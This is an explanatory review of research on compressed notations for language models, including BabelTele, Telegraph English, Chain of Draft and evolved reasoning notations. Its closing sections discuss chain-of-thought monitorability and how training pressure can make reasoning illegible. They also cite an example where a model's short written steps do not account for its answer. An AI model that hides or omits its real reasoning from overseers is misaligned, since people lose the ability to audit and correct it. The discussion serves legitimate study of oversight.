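BabelTele borrows words from several languages, along with mathematical symbols and emoji. Duan and colleagues tried to avoid borrowing by barring the original words from their search, but the resulting strings worked much less well.

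### Recovering or guessing

A model can correctly answer a question about a compressed text without finding the answer in it. Li and colleagues give the example of a passage on why researchers build larger language models. The compression program deleted the explanation that more parameters should improve performance, but the model still supplied it when asked. They count this as a success, because a message can leave out what its reader already knows. But the answer came from what the model had already learned, so it would have been the same if the passage had given a different reason.

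A plainer case comes from GPT-4's attempts to restore Jiang and colleagues' compressed prompts. The original problem was to count the fruits in a list of six fruits and three musical instruments. Compression removed almost the whole list but kept "the answer is 6". GPT-4 wrote a new problem about a basket holding a blackberry, an apple, a pear, a plum, a peach and an orange. The total was right, and the plum and the orange happened to be in the original too, but the instruments were missing. A test that checked only the total would have scored this restoration as fully correct.

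GPT-4 did better with Sam's highlighters, restoring all nine steps of the solution. Sam repacks five boxes of 30 pens, or 150 pens, but the original solution counts only 30 and arrives at a profit of $115 instead of $95. GPT-4 repeated this error, so it was not simply solving the problem from scratch. But it could have worked backwards from the 115 in the last line or memorized the problem from a public dataset.

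Invented or very recent facts rule out memory, but a model may still guess from the topic or from the choices in a multiple-choice question. Cao and colleagues measured this by replacing the letters of the words with random ones and asking the same questions. They then calculated how much of the possible gain over that baseline the scrambled text preserved:

share recovered = (accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) / (accuracy with original text − accuracy with random letters)

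Suppose a model scores 90% with the original text, 80% with shorthand and 40% with random letters. The share of the content it recovered from the shorthand is (80 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 80%. Dividing 80 by 90 gives 89%, which is too high because it includes points the model can score without the content. GPT-4 scored 87.8% by the corrected measure when every word was scrambled.

Average scores can hide the loss of important details. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025) examined a method that compresses passages into vectors. Depending on the topic, the model could often name the main person or thing in the passage, but it frequently lost dates and other numbers. Dates are much harder than names to guess from a passage's topic.

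Researchers could test for such losses by writing each passage in two versions that differ in one fact. One might say that Ray paid Lu and the other that Lu paid Ray. Other pairs could add a "not" or change a pressure limit from 50 to 80. The compressor would shorten both versions without seeing the question, and the reader would have to answer it correctly for both. A reader that relies on prior knowledge would give the same answer for both versions and get one wrong.

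## Experiments that measured readability and recoverability separately

In experiments published in June 2026, Zhu and colleagues had models rewrite documents in a shorthand called BabelTele, then had students and a model answer the same questions about them. They also varied which model wrote the shorthand and which one read it, and tried it in agents' messages and saved notes.

### How models write BabelTele

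BabelTele has no dictionary or grammar, and nobody trained a model to write it. Zhu and colleagues simply put a short prompt in front of each document, asking for a version meant for "another equally intelligent LLM" (large language model) and not for a person. The prompt has four directions:

- Ignore the grammar of any single language and pick the densest words from all of them, including German compounds and Japanese kanji.
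- Replace conjunctions, emotions and long sentences with emoji, mathematical symbols or punctuation where useful.
- Make the result clear to any model without a codebook.
- Keep all the information and details.

Asking a model to lose nothing doesn't guarantee that it will lose nothing, so the experiments had to measure how much survived.

In one short example, an explanation of photosynthesis became a string that begins with 光合, Chinese for photosynthesis, and ends with `💧-e-,CO2+e-`. A reader who remembers school chemistry could work out that the ending means water loses electrons and carbon dioxide gains them. This takes some care, because the first dash in `-e-` means "minus" and the second is the electron's negative charge.

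The court judgment about the flat is harder. These are some more pieces of it:

| BabelTele | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `π(Appellee):万小霞` | The plaintiff, Wan Xiaxia, is the one responding to the appeal. |
| `2013-01: Main cert done, indiv=⊘` | By January 2013 the building had its main title certificate, but there was still none for the individual flat. |
| `paid Δ1 120k借用资质(borrow qual)` | The appellants had paid the developer 120,000 yuan to use its business qualifications. |
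| `Ct2"Δ234+Δ1=Non-corp JV(联营体)"` | The appeal court treated the appellants and the developer as an unincorporated joint venture. |
| `驳回上诉,维持原判` | Appeal dismissed, original judgment upheld. |

American law students write π for the plaintiff and Δ for the defendant in their notes, so Δ234 means defendants 2, 3 and 4. A Chinese lawyer would recognize the last line as a stock phrase but might be puzzled by the Greek letters. The model also kept some redundancy, since after 借用资质 it added "borrow qual", the same phrase in abbreviated English.

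The compressed text misplaces two details from the opening of the judgment. Its header describes the document as the second court's judgment but gives the case number of the first court's judgment. It also puts 17 August 2018 in the heading for the second court's evidence and ruling, although that is the day the court accepted the case. A model asked when the court ruled could easily give that date. A check that only looked for the number and the date would have missed both errors, because both details are still in the text.

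### Students and a model on the same passages

Zhu and colleagues tested readability and recoverability on the same texts. They took 10 long passages from QuALITY, a 2022 reading-comprehension benchmark, with three multiple-choice questions on each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote a BabelTele version and an ordinary prose summary of each passage. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, was one of the models used to calculate perplexity.

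| | Original | Summary | BabelTele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale–Chall score | 10.28 | 13.51 | 16.70 |
| Difficult words | 36% | 56% | 80% |
| Perplexity for Llama-3-8B | 9.63 | 11.32 | 176.60 |
| Students' accuracy | 56.1% | Not tested | 35.8% |

Half of the rise in the Dale–Chall score had already happened in the summary, which Gemini wrote for people, so the score rises for condensed writing in general as well as for shorthand. Perplexity separates shorthand from ordinary condensed writing much better. It hardly changed between the original and the summary, then rose almost sixteenfold between the summary and BabelTele. Average surprisal per token rose from about 3.3 bits in the original to about 7.5 in BabelTele.

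The students' scores are the direct evidence on readability. Dividing 35.8 by 56.1 suggests that they kept 64% of their performance. With the same kind of correction for guessing that Cao and colleagues used, the share they recovered was much smaller:

(35.8 − 25) / (56.1 − 25) ≈ 35%

Gemini answered the same questions from the shorthand with high accuracy and no comparable drop. Zhu and colleagues averaged the model results over three runs because a model's answers vary between runs.

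The shorthand was clearly not equally useful to the students and Gemini. But Gemini was reading its own writing, and with only 30 questions, each one counts for more than three percentage points. The high perplexity was also measured with Llama and similar base models, which are trained only to continue text. Gemini was further trained to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how predictable the shorthand was to Gemini.

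### Different writers and readers

Zhu and colleagues tested whether BabelTele was a private code that only the model that wrote it could read. They had several models compress the same documents, then had each model answer questions from every compressed version. They used 214 questions from QuALITY and 180 from LongBench v2, a benchmark of longer documents. The models did not see the questions while compressing.

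The table gives the QuALITY results for three of the readers. Each figure is the reader's accuracy with the shorthand divided by its accuracy with the original.

| Reader | DeepSeek's text | Gemini's text | GPT's text | Claude's text | Qwen's text | Kimi's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 89.2% | 88.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 85.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen | 82.2% | 88.6% | 98.0% | 92.1% | 78.7% | 74.3% |
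| Kimi | 86.4% | 85.1% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 77.4% | 73.9% |

All three readers could use all six models' shorthand to some extent, and a model wasn't necessarily the best reader of its own. Kimi kept 73.9% of its accuracy when reading its own shorthand, while Claude kept 80.8% of its accuracy with the same text. This is strong evidence against a private code. The models seem to rely on conventions they all learned from human writing.

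In this table, retention depends more on the writer than on the reader. Averaged over the three readers, it ranges from 76% for Kimi's text to 98% for GPT's. The readers' own averages over the six writers range only from 86% for Qwen to 90% for Claude. Some of the difference between writers comes from length, though, because each model chose how much to cut. Gemini cut the most, removing more than 95% of the text. GPT-5.4 kept about three-quarters of it, which may be the main reason its shorthand is easy to use.

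The 99.5% in the best pairs matches Zhu and colleagues' headline figure for meaning preserved. For Claude, the percentages correspond to 203 correct answers out of 214 from the original passages and 202 from the shorthand, a net difference of one. Claude could have lost six correct answers and gained five others. The result for Kimi reading its own text is much clearer, with correct answers falling from 199 to 147.

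Zhu and colleagues also tested whether bigger models read shorthand better. They kept Gemini as the writer and tried five models from Alibaba's Qwen family as readers.

| Reader | Accuracy with original | Accuracy with BabelTele | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 79.0% | 64.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.6% | 80.8% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90.7% | 75.7% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 93.9% | 79.9% | 85.1% |
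| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 90.2% | 79.4% | 88.1% |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The share of accuracy kept doesn't rise steadily with model size. The 397-billion-parameter model did best on the originals but got two fewer questions right than the 27-billion one on the shorthand. Zhu and colleagues concluded that size alone doesn't explain the ability.

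However, total size may be the wrong thing to compare. The "A3B" and "A17B" in two of the names mean that those models use only about 3 billion and 17 billion parameters for each token. The percentage that the three Qwen3.5 models keep rises with the number of parameters in use, from 83.5% to 85.1% to 88.3%, but three models are too few to establish or rule out a trend.

### Agents' messages and memories

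Zhu and colleagues tested compression with agents, which have to act on what they read rather than answer multiple-choice questions. They built a two-agent system and ran it on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks, compressing each intermediate message before it reached the other agent. When both agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro, the messages used 39% fewer tokens and the final score was 96.6% of the score with uncompressed messages. When one was Gemini and the other GPT-5.4, the messages used 44% fewer tokens and the final score was 99.7% of the uncompressed score.

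Both losses were small, and the mixed pair lost less than the matched pair, which again is the opposite of what one would expect from a private code. But the experiment compared shorthand only with messages that nobody had tried to shorten. Agents often write at length, and telling them to be brief in plain English might have saved many of the same tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that agents needed shorthand to save those tokens, only that they could work with it.

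The memory experiment did include a readable alternative. It used LoCoMo, a benchmark of 10 long conversations, each with dozens of sessions of about 700 tokens. Gemini compressed each session separately. For each question, the system found the four most relevant sessions, and Gemini answered from those.

| Stored form | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 2,820 | 64.81% |
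| Prose summary | 1,366 | 61.05% |
| BabelTele | 1,382 | 62.53% |

Storing an agent's memory as a readable summary instead of in BabelTele lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in this test, at almost the same length. The BabelTele system also kept a separate summary of each compressed session, not written in shorthand, and compared each question with these summaries to find the relevant sessions.

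Compression also saved less here than with long documents, leaving about half the tokens. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the short sessions. Messages between agents are often short too, so the headline figure of 27.9% is probably a poor guide to how much shorthand would save on them.

### What a shorter passage costs to read

Models that read shorthand often write more reasoning before they answer. In the QuALITY test, Claude wrote an average of 116 tokens with the original passages and 152 with its own shorthand. DeepSeek's average rose from 473 to 2,493 when it read Kimi's shorthand. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when the compression is severe, a model may need extra steps to reconstruct or locate the evidence.

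Reasoning is output, which usually costs more per token than input. The net saving therefore depends on the ratio between the two prices:

net saving = input tokens removed − (output price / input price) × extra reasoning tokens

Here the unit of saving is the full price of one input token. DeepSeek lists its V4-Pro model at $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, so an output token costs twice as much as an input token. Suppose a 5,000-token passage shrinks to 27.9% of its length, or 1,395 tokens, and a model reads it to answer one question.

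| | Claude reading its own text | DeepSeek reading Kimi's text |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens removed | 3,605 | 3,605 |
| Extra reasoning tokens | 36 | 2,020 |
| Cost of the extra reasoning | 72 | 4,040 |
| Net saving | 3,533 | −435 |

With Claude, compression saves nearly the full cost of the tokens it removes. It increases the total cost with DeepSeek, and would do so whenever the ratio of output price to input price was above about 1.8. At a ratio of five, DeepSeek's extra reasoning would cost as much as 10,100 input tokens, twice the cost of reading the original passage. Compression would still save money with Claude at any ratio below about 100.

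The result here also depends heavily on which model wrote the shorthand. When DeepSeek read Claude's shorthand, its reasoning grew by only 155 tokens, which would leave a net saving of 3,295 tokens. This calculation uses the same 27.9% for every writer so that only the reasoning varies. In practice, text length and answer accuracy also vary between writers.

Writing the shorthand also costs money. The compressing model reads all 5,000 tokens and writes 1,395, which at the same price ratio costs as much as 7,790 input tokens, not counting any reasoning. Even the Claude pair would only recover that cost on the third reading, so shorthand makes little financial sense for a message that one agent will read once.

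Caching is a cheaper alternative to shorthand for text that models read many times. The provider stores a passage it has already processed and charges less for using it again. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for cached text on many of its models, and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.1. At 10%, removing 3,605 tokens saves the equivalent of 361 tokens at full price. Subtracting 72 for the extra reasoning leaves a net saving of 289. At 2.5%, the net saving is 18. DeepSeek charges 1/120 of its normal price for cached text, so the shorthand would save the equivalent of 30 tokens but add 72.

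Reading shorthand can reduce how much a model reasons. On the longer LongBench documents, Gemini's reasoning fell from 6,268 tokens to 3,727 when it read Qwen's shorthand, though DeepSeek's rose whichever model wrote the shorthand. Zhu and colleagues treat these counts as information about running costs, not as a measure of how well a model understood the text.

Even when shorthand saves no money, it can help by fitting more content into the context window. Zhu and colleagues tested this by asking models questions about collections of code that averaged 1.65 million tokens. The models' windows held 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, and the comparison was between BabelTele and cutting off whatever didn't fit. With BabelTele, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 62.1% for a Qwen model, from 62.1% to 72.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 44.8% to 48.3% for Kimi. All six percentages match whole numbers of correct answers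 out of 29, which would make the gains two, three and one correct answers. Cutting off most of a collection is also an easy method to beat, and a readable summary of the whole collection might have done as well.

### Readable text of the same length

Zhu and colleagues compared BabelTele with readable summaries and with LLMLingua-2, a program that deletes the tokens it classifies as unimportant. They tested all three methods on QuALITY and on MeetingBank, a collection of city council transcripts. Because a model can't hit an exact length, they used 13 versions of the BabelTele prompt to get texts of many lengths, and plotted accuracy against length for each method. BabelTele outperformed the other two methods, even on MeetingBank, which supplied LLMLingua-2's main training data.

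It isn't clear that BabelTele outperformed the summary because it was unreadable. A model asked for a summary normally omits some content, while the BabelTele prompt instructs it to keep everything. The two texts therefore differ in what the model was supposed to preserve as well as in their language. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test a dense but readable notation written under the same instruction.

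Telegraph English comes close. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Telegraph English*, describe it as a notation with about 40 symbols, each with one fixed meaning, and one fact to a line. Its rules put accuracy ahead of brevity, so very dense passages sometimes come out longer than they went in. Bei, Arbuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compression Is Not One Thing*, used a simpler version with short labels in place of most symbols:

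`Barack Obama @born Honolulu | Honolulu @capital_of Hawaii | Hawaii @state_in United States`

Most English readers could follow Telegraph English without help. Bei and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write it and a much smaller model, Qwen-3.5-9B, answer questions that required combining facts from the text, such as a person's birthplace and the state it belongs to. For comparison, they also tested Qwen on the full text, on the output of LLMLingua-2 set to keep half the tokens, and on a prose summary by Claude cut to the same length as the Telegraph English. The table shows the advantage of Telegraph English in points on a 100-point scale, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct one.

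| Question set | Over the full text | Over LLMLingua-2 | Over the prose summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | +4.8 | +7.7 | +11.9 |
| 2Wiki | +1.5 (unclear) | +1.6 (unclear) | +0.3 (unclear) |
| HotpotQA | −2.3 | −2.9 | +2.0 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Telegraph English clearly beat the summary on one of three question sets and lost to both LLMLingua-2 and the full text on HotpotQA. Bei and colleagues predicted that its advantage over the full text would grow with the number of facts a question required, but found no such effect.

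Even the large gain on MuSiQue is partly a result of how the summaries were shortened. Claude wrote them without a fixed length, and a program then cut off the ends. The shortened summaries contained about half as many of the names in the source as the Telegraph English did. Before the cut, they were 1.59 times as long and contained 78%. If Claude had written to the right length from the start, it could have chosen which names to keep.

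These results suggest that some of the benefit of shorthand comes from dropping articles and connecting words, which doesn't require mixing languages or using emoji. They don't show whether a readable notation can be as short as BabelTele. In Arbuzov and colleagues' tests, Telegraph English kept an average of 58.5% of the tokens, about twice BabelTele's headline figure, but neither team compared the two notations directly.

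Arbuzov and colleagues also report beating LLMLingua-2 "at matched compression ratios", but the ratios were only roughly equal. They set LLMLingua-2 to keep 50% of the tokens, so the Telegraph English text was longer. On questions about main facts, GPT-4.1 scored 99.1% from Telegraph English and 99.0% from LLMLingua-2, a gap small enough that the extra length could explain it.

### Small details and multiple-choice questions

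Arbuzov and colleagues wrote a harder set of multiple-choice questions to test how well small details survive. The questions covered qualifications, conditions and exact figures, and the wrong options were very close to the right one, such as 4.3% instead of 4.8%.

Only GPT-4o-mini was tested on both sets of questions. Telegraph English lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points on the main facts and 9.5 points on the fine details. LLMLingua-2 lowered it by 4.5 and 11.8 points. The same compressed text can therefore look almost lossless or noticeably damaged, depending on whether the questions cover main facts or fine details.

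One of the failures involved a legal deadline, "no later than 30 calendar days after receipt of written notice", which was compressed to `DEADLINE=30D-AFTER-NOTICE`. The question was whether the deadline was in calendar or business days, but the compressed text no longer included that information. It had also lost the word "receipt", so it was unclear whether the 30 days began when the notice was sent or when it arrived. Arbuzov and colleagues blame the notation, which has no way to distinguish calendar days from business days, rather than the model that used it.

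The showcase example for Telegraph English has a similar problem. In the original sentence, machine learning cut false positives in medical tests "by approximately 12% compared to traditional methods". The Telegraph English version, `FALSE-POSITIVE-12%`, omits both "approximately" and the comparison, and its minus sign looks exactly like the hyphen before it.

Zhu and colleagues describe QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages, as a test of whether fine-grained evidence survives. But scores on chosen questions can't show whether a text kept details nobody asked about, such as the date of a court's ruling. Some answers may not have come from the shorthand, since QuALITY had been public for four years and the models could have seen its passages in training.

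Allowing only for guesses among four options, Kimi recovered about 64% of the content from its own shorthand, not 74%:

(68.7 − 25) / (93.0 − 25) ≈ 64%

That is still nearly twice the students' 35%, although the two figures come from different sets of questions. So the difference between people and models doesn't depend on picking the best pair.

### "Partially decoupled"

Zhu and colleagues conclude that readability, resemblance to ordinary language and recoverability "can be partially decoupled". Their results for both humans and models fall short of full decoupling, which would let a writer make a text as unreadable as they liked without making it any less useful to a model.

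The students had no training in BabelTele and no glossary, so their low scores don't show how well people could read it with practice. Stenographers, for comparison, need months to learn shorthand. A one-page key explaining π, Δ and K might have raised the scores considerably, and so might choosing readers who knew both Chinese and English. The models, by contrast, had already learned from text in many languages and notations.

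The students also found the originals difficult and answered barely more than half the questions correctly. Long passages and limited patience must have played some part. Because the questionnaire compared only the originals with BabelTele, it can't show how much of the further drop came from the strange notation and how much from compressing a long story. If students had also read the summaries, a score near 56% would have suggested that the notation caused the drop, while a score near 36% would have suggested that the compression did. With only ten passages, the result could also depend heavily on which stories Zhu and colleagues chose.

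Models were usually somewhat less accurate with shorthand and often needed more reasoning. Claude lost almost no accuracy when reading its own shorthand, but other pairs of writer and reader lost a quarter of theirs, and DeepSeek wrote five times as much reasoning when reading Kimi's. Text that was hard for people was often harder for models too, though to a much smaller degree. Zhu and colleagues say that the results depend on the task and on which models write and read, and they present BabelTele as a way to probe what models can do, not as a finished protocol.

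Arbuzov and colleagues found the same limit while designing Telegraph English. Early versions allowed long chains of symbols, which were opaque even to GPT-4, so the rules now allow no more than three symbols in a row.

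## Whether models can reason in shorthand

BabelTele shortens a document that somebody has already written, whereas a model writing a chain of thought is still working out the answer. The text carries information forward, such as the result of an earlier step, and it also gives the model more steps of computation. Shorthand may preserve all of the information and still leave the model with too few steps to work out the answer.

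### The two jobs of written reasoning

A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers, one after another. A model with 60 layers that answers immediately can take at most 60 steps in sequence before the first token of its answer. If it writes 100 tokens of reasoning first, each one goes back in as input for later tokens to build on, which raises the limit to 60 × 101 = 6,060 steps. Cutting the reasoning to 25 tokens lowers the limit to 60 × 26 = 1,560.

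To multiply 47 by 36, a model might write "47 × 30 = 1410, 47 × 6 = 282, 1410 + 282 = 1692", or only "47 × 36 = 1692". Anyone who needs the product later can get it from either version. But with the short version, the model has to do the whole multiplication before it writes the first digit of the answer.

Compressors save space by deleting what the reader could infer. In a mathematics problem, a reader with unlimited computing power could infer all of the reasoning, because the question already determines the answer. A real model still needs the written steps, because inferring the missing ones takes the same computation the model would have written down.

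The number of tokens only limits how much computation a model can do, and many tokens add little. A model that opens with "Let's think through this step by step" gets several hundred more steps of computation but may do nothing useful with them. Shortening the reasoning does no harm when it removes padding like this.

*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes a way to count the steps a model can take in sequence without putting anything into natural language. It treats ordinary written reasoning as natural language even if length penalties or other training have made it illegible. A model with a low count would therefore have to write out any long chain of reasoning, but people may still be unable to read what it writes.

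Written reasoning accounts for much of what recent models can do. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the length of task that models could complete without a chain of thought. That length took about twice as long to double as an earlier study had found for models that could write out their reasoning. Redwood's explanation is that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. The earlier study used software tasks and Redwood used a wider range of questions, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

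### Drafts of five words

The simplest way to shorten reasoning is to ask for less of it. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told models to think step by step but use at most five words per step, and gave them a few handwritten examples. In one problem, Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny and has 12 left. An ordinary chain of thought takes six numbered steps to find how many he gave away. The draft is `20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8`, which most people can read as easily as the longer version.

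The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens written in brackets. The sports questions ask whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

| Task and model | Direct answer | Chain of Draft | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 53.3% (1) | 91.1% (44) | 95.4% (205) |
| GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% (1) | 91.4% (40) | 95.8% (190) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.9% (17) | 52.5% (98) | 70.7% (195) |
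| GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 61.9% (5) | 65.5% (74) | 90.4% (249) |
| Sports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.6% (1) | 97.3% (14) | 93.2% (189) |

Cao and colleagues' correction for guessing also works here, with direct-answer accuracy as the baseline. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's drafts kept (91.1 − 53.3)/(95.4 − 53.3), or 90%, of the gain from reasoning, using about a fifth of the tokens. Most of the ordinary reasoning was evidently unnecessary, though the share of wrong answers nearly doubled, from 4.6% to 8.9%. The small Llama model kept 73% of the gain, and a 2.3-billion-parameter model from Zoom, where Xu and colleagues work, kept 63%. These lower figures are consistent with small models doing less in each step and so needing more steps.

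Xu and colleagues report that drafts need "as little as only 7.6% of the tokens". That figure comes from Claude's result on the sports questions. Claude could already answer most of these in a single token, so the figure is a poor guide to problems that need a lot of reasoning.

The number of steps isn't the whole explanation either. Without examples to imitate, Claude wrote longer drafts on GSM8K than it did with examples, but scored only 3.6 points higher than when it answered directly. Xu and colleagues suspect that models need examples because this style of reasoning is rare in training data.

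### Evolving a notation

Instead of prescribing a terse style, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, had models invent their own. Their system is called Communicative Language Symbolism Routing, or CLSR. It aims for languages that models can use "without caring about human readability", as the lay summary of *When LLMs Develop Languages* puts it. The system develops them in a loop:

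1. The model reads worked examples from a benchmark's training questions and designs a notation that uses as few tokens as possible without losing the ability to reason. It writes out a symbol table, a grammar, rules for use and an answer format. The default is 100 notations.
2. The model solves a new batch of questions with each notation. The system records whether each answer is right and how many tokens it took.
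3. The system selects the correct solutions and, among those, the shortest.
4. The model reads the selected solutions along with the notations behind them, then refines or combines those notations. The best notations also pass unchanged into the next generation.
5. The loop repeats with further batches. Pei and colleagues used the fifth generation for their main tests.

The same model then acts as a router, using a one-line description of each notation to choose which to use for each new question. The line `[ALG1] linear/eq | perf:.81/42` means that ALG1 suits linear equations, gets 81% of answers right and typically takes 42 tokens. The router can pick one notation, take a majority vote among several, or pass the result of one to another. For example, to find the acceleration of a 2 kg mass pulled by a force of 10 newtons, the model might write a = F/m in a physics notation, then put in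 the numbers in an algebra notation to get 5 m/s².

The agents are copies of a model that start from different examples and random seeds, though Pei and colleagues describe the process as many agents developing a language together. The models' parameters never change, so all of a model's information about a notation comes from the description in its prompt and what it had already learned about similar notations.

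### What the notations save

Pei and colleagues' headline result is that CLSR cuts generated tokens by a factor of three to six while maintaining accuracy. The cuts are generally smaller in their main comparison, which covers four models and seven benchmarks. They range from a factor of 1.6 to 5.0, and are at least three in 12 of the 28 cases. They are smallest overall on AIME, a competition for strong mathematics students at American schools, where they range from 1.6 to 2.7.

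CLSR did clearly better than other terse styles. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Constrained chain of thought limits total length, and Sketch-of-Thought uses terse styles that people designed.

| Style | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 60.2% (276) | 87.2% (878) | 46.1% (4,234) |
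| Chain of Draft | 55.6% (125) | 74.5% (389) | 30.2% (2,610) |
| Constrained chain of thought | 50.2% (135) | 78.4% (423) | 36.7% (2,805) |
| Sketch-of-Thought | 58.5% (118) | 81.3% (294) | 38.0% (2,637) |
| CLSR | 60.4% (96) | 86.8% (257) | 43.7% (2,361) |

On AIME, Chain of Draft lowered accuracy by 15.9 points and CLSR lowered it by 2.4, although CLSR used fewer tokens. CLSR may have done better because its notations evolved on training questions from the same benchmarks, while Chain of Draft is a fixed instruction. But when Pei and colleagues left out the notations from the domain they were testing, Qwen3-8B still scored 86.4% on MATH-500, so exposure to similar questions explains little of the advantage.

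A separate test limited the system to one round of reasoning. On MATH-500, this cut the tokens from 905 to 134, and accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 86.2%. On AIME, the cut was proportionally smaller, from 4,502 tokens to 1,047, but accuracy fell from 46.6% to 38.4%. Three rounds brought accuracy back to 46.8% with 3,314 tokens. Harder problems seem to need a minimum amount of written work in any notation, which fits the idea that written reasoning supplies steps of computation.

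Pei and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the length of reasoning. In simplified form:

expected tokens ≥ information needed about the answer / most information one token can reveal

This limit accounts only for conveying information. If a question has four equally likely options, naming the right one takes 2 bits, which a single letter can carry. The formula would therefore allow a one-token answer, but models often need hundreds of tokens to work out which letter is correct.

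Counting only generated tokens leaves out the cost of reading the notations. A full description takes 500 to 2,000 tokens, and the router also has to read the short descriptions. If this adds 1,000 input tokens per question, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the extra reading costs as much as 200 output tokens. CLSR would still save money on MATH-500, where it saves 621 output tokens in the table above. On MMLU-Pro it saves only 180, so it would cost more than ordinary reasoning.

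Caching reduces this overhead because the descriptions stay the same between questions. With cached descriptions included, Pei and colleagues report a 3.1-fold reduction on MATH-500, compared with 3.6-fold for generated tokens alone. Reading the descriptions has less effect on the time saved. On a consumer graphics card, Qwen3-8B took 148 milliseconds to read 1,024 tokens and begin its answer, then about 12 milliseconds for each further token, so reading a description of that length takes about as long as writing a dozen tokens. Evolving the notations took several days on eight such cards, which is worthwhile only for a system that will answer a great many questions.

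### Partly readable notations

The evolved notations stayed readable instead of turning into arbitrary strings. One AIME problem is to find the average of all three-digit palindromes, numbers such as 383 that read the same in both directions. The model listed the palindromes as P, noted that there are 90, and wrote `d: S = sum(P); t: S = 49500; c: mean = S / n`. Anyone who remembers some algebra can follow this and confirm that the average is 550.

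Pei and colleagues attribute this partial readability to what the models had learned from people. Like BabelTele, the notations borrow symbols that models already know, and selection for correct, concise answers tends to preserve those symbols. The researchers base this explanation on a handful of printed examples, not tests with readers. They also warn that compact reasoning could make auditing harder.

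The notations also work for models that did not design them, though with some loss of accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.4% on MATH-500 with notations from the much smaller Qwen3-8B, compared with 64.3% for ordinary reasoning, and wrote a third as many tokens. Qwen3-8B itself fell from 86.8% with its own notations to 81.8% with those from Qwen3-4B, while Qwen3-4B lost only 0.6 points when it used Qwen3-8B's. The quality of the designer therefore seems to matter more than whether a model uses its own notations, much as the writer mattered more than the reader with BabelTele.

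Another example is easy to read but gives a false account of how to get the answer. The problem asks how many ways eight people can sit around a table if no two of Alice, Bob and Eve can sit next to each other. The right answer is 1,440. The other five people can sit in 24 ways, and the three can then take separate gaps between them in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways. The model defined three quantities as 7!, 4! and 5 and multiplied them. Their product is 604,800, but the model wrote 1,440. It must have either worked out that number in steps it did not write down or remembered it from a public set of problems.

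The ordinary chain of thought for the same problem reached the wrong answer, but a reader can find the mistake. When counting seatings where the three sit in a row, the model treated each of them as next to both of the others, which is impossible at a table for eight. An auditor can learn more from this chain than from the short version, even though the short version was correct. The evolution loop selects for correct answers and few tokens, so it would favour the short version.

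*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. The seating solution is fairly legible but has poor coverage. Expanding it into full sentences would make it more legible without supplying the missing steps.

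### Rewards for correct answers

CLSR selects notations while leaving the model alone. Reinforcement learning changes the model, by letting it attempt problems and making the successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, only the answer counts:

reward = 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

Two attempts that reach the same right answer get the same reward, even if one reasons in clear English and the other in a mixture of languages. Reasoning usually starts out readable because the model learned from human text, and developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. But if odd wording is more common in successful attempts, training will make it more common still, whether or not it helped, and a penalty for length favours shorthand directly.

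*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says that scaling up reinforcement learning could make models' reasoning less legible. It also says that training the output to look good can have the opposite effect, even if no one grades the reasoning, because the same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the output.

The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 math exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages.

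For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with several thousand readable examples and added a language-consistency reward:

language consistency = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek rewarded a chain of thought according to the share of its words that were in the question's language, so one with 90 English words out of 100 would score 0.9 on an English question. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people preferred the more readable text.

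The lower performance doesn't prove that mixing languages helped R1-Zero think, because any second goal can reduce performance on the first. The reward is also a narrow test of readability, since a page of disconnected English words would earn the full reward.

Later developers have differed over whether to grade the reasoning as well as the output during training. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reports that Qwen3 went through preference training after its reasoning training. Qwen did not specify whether the preference training applied only to outputs, and the analysis assumes that it also applied to the reasoning. OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but did so by accident for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing),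 but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

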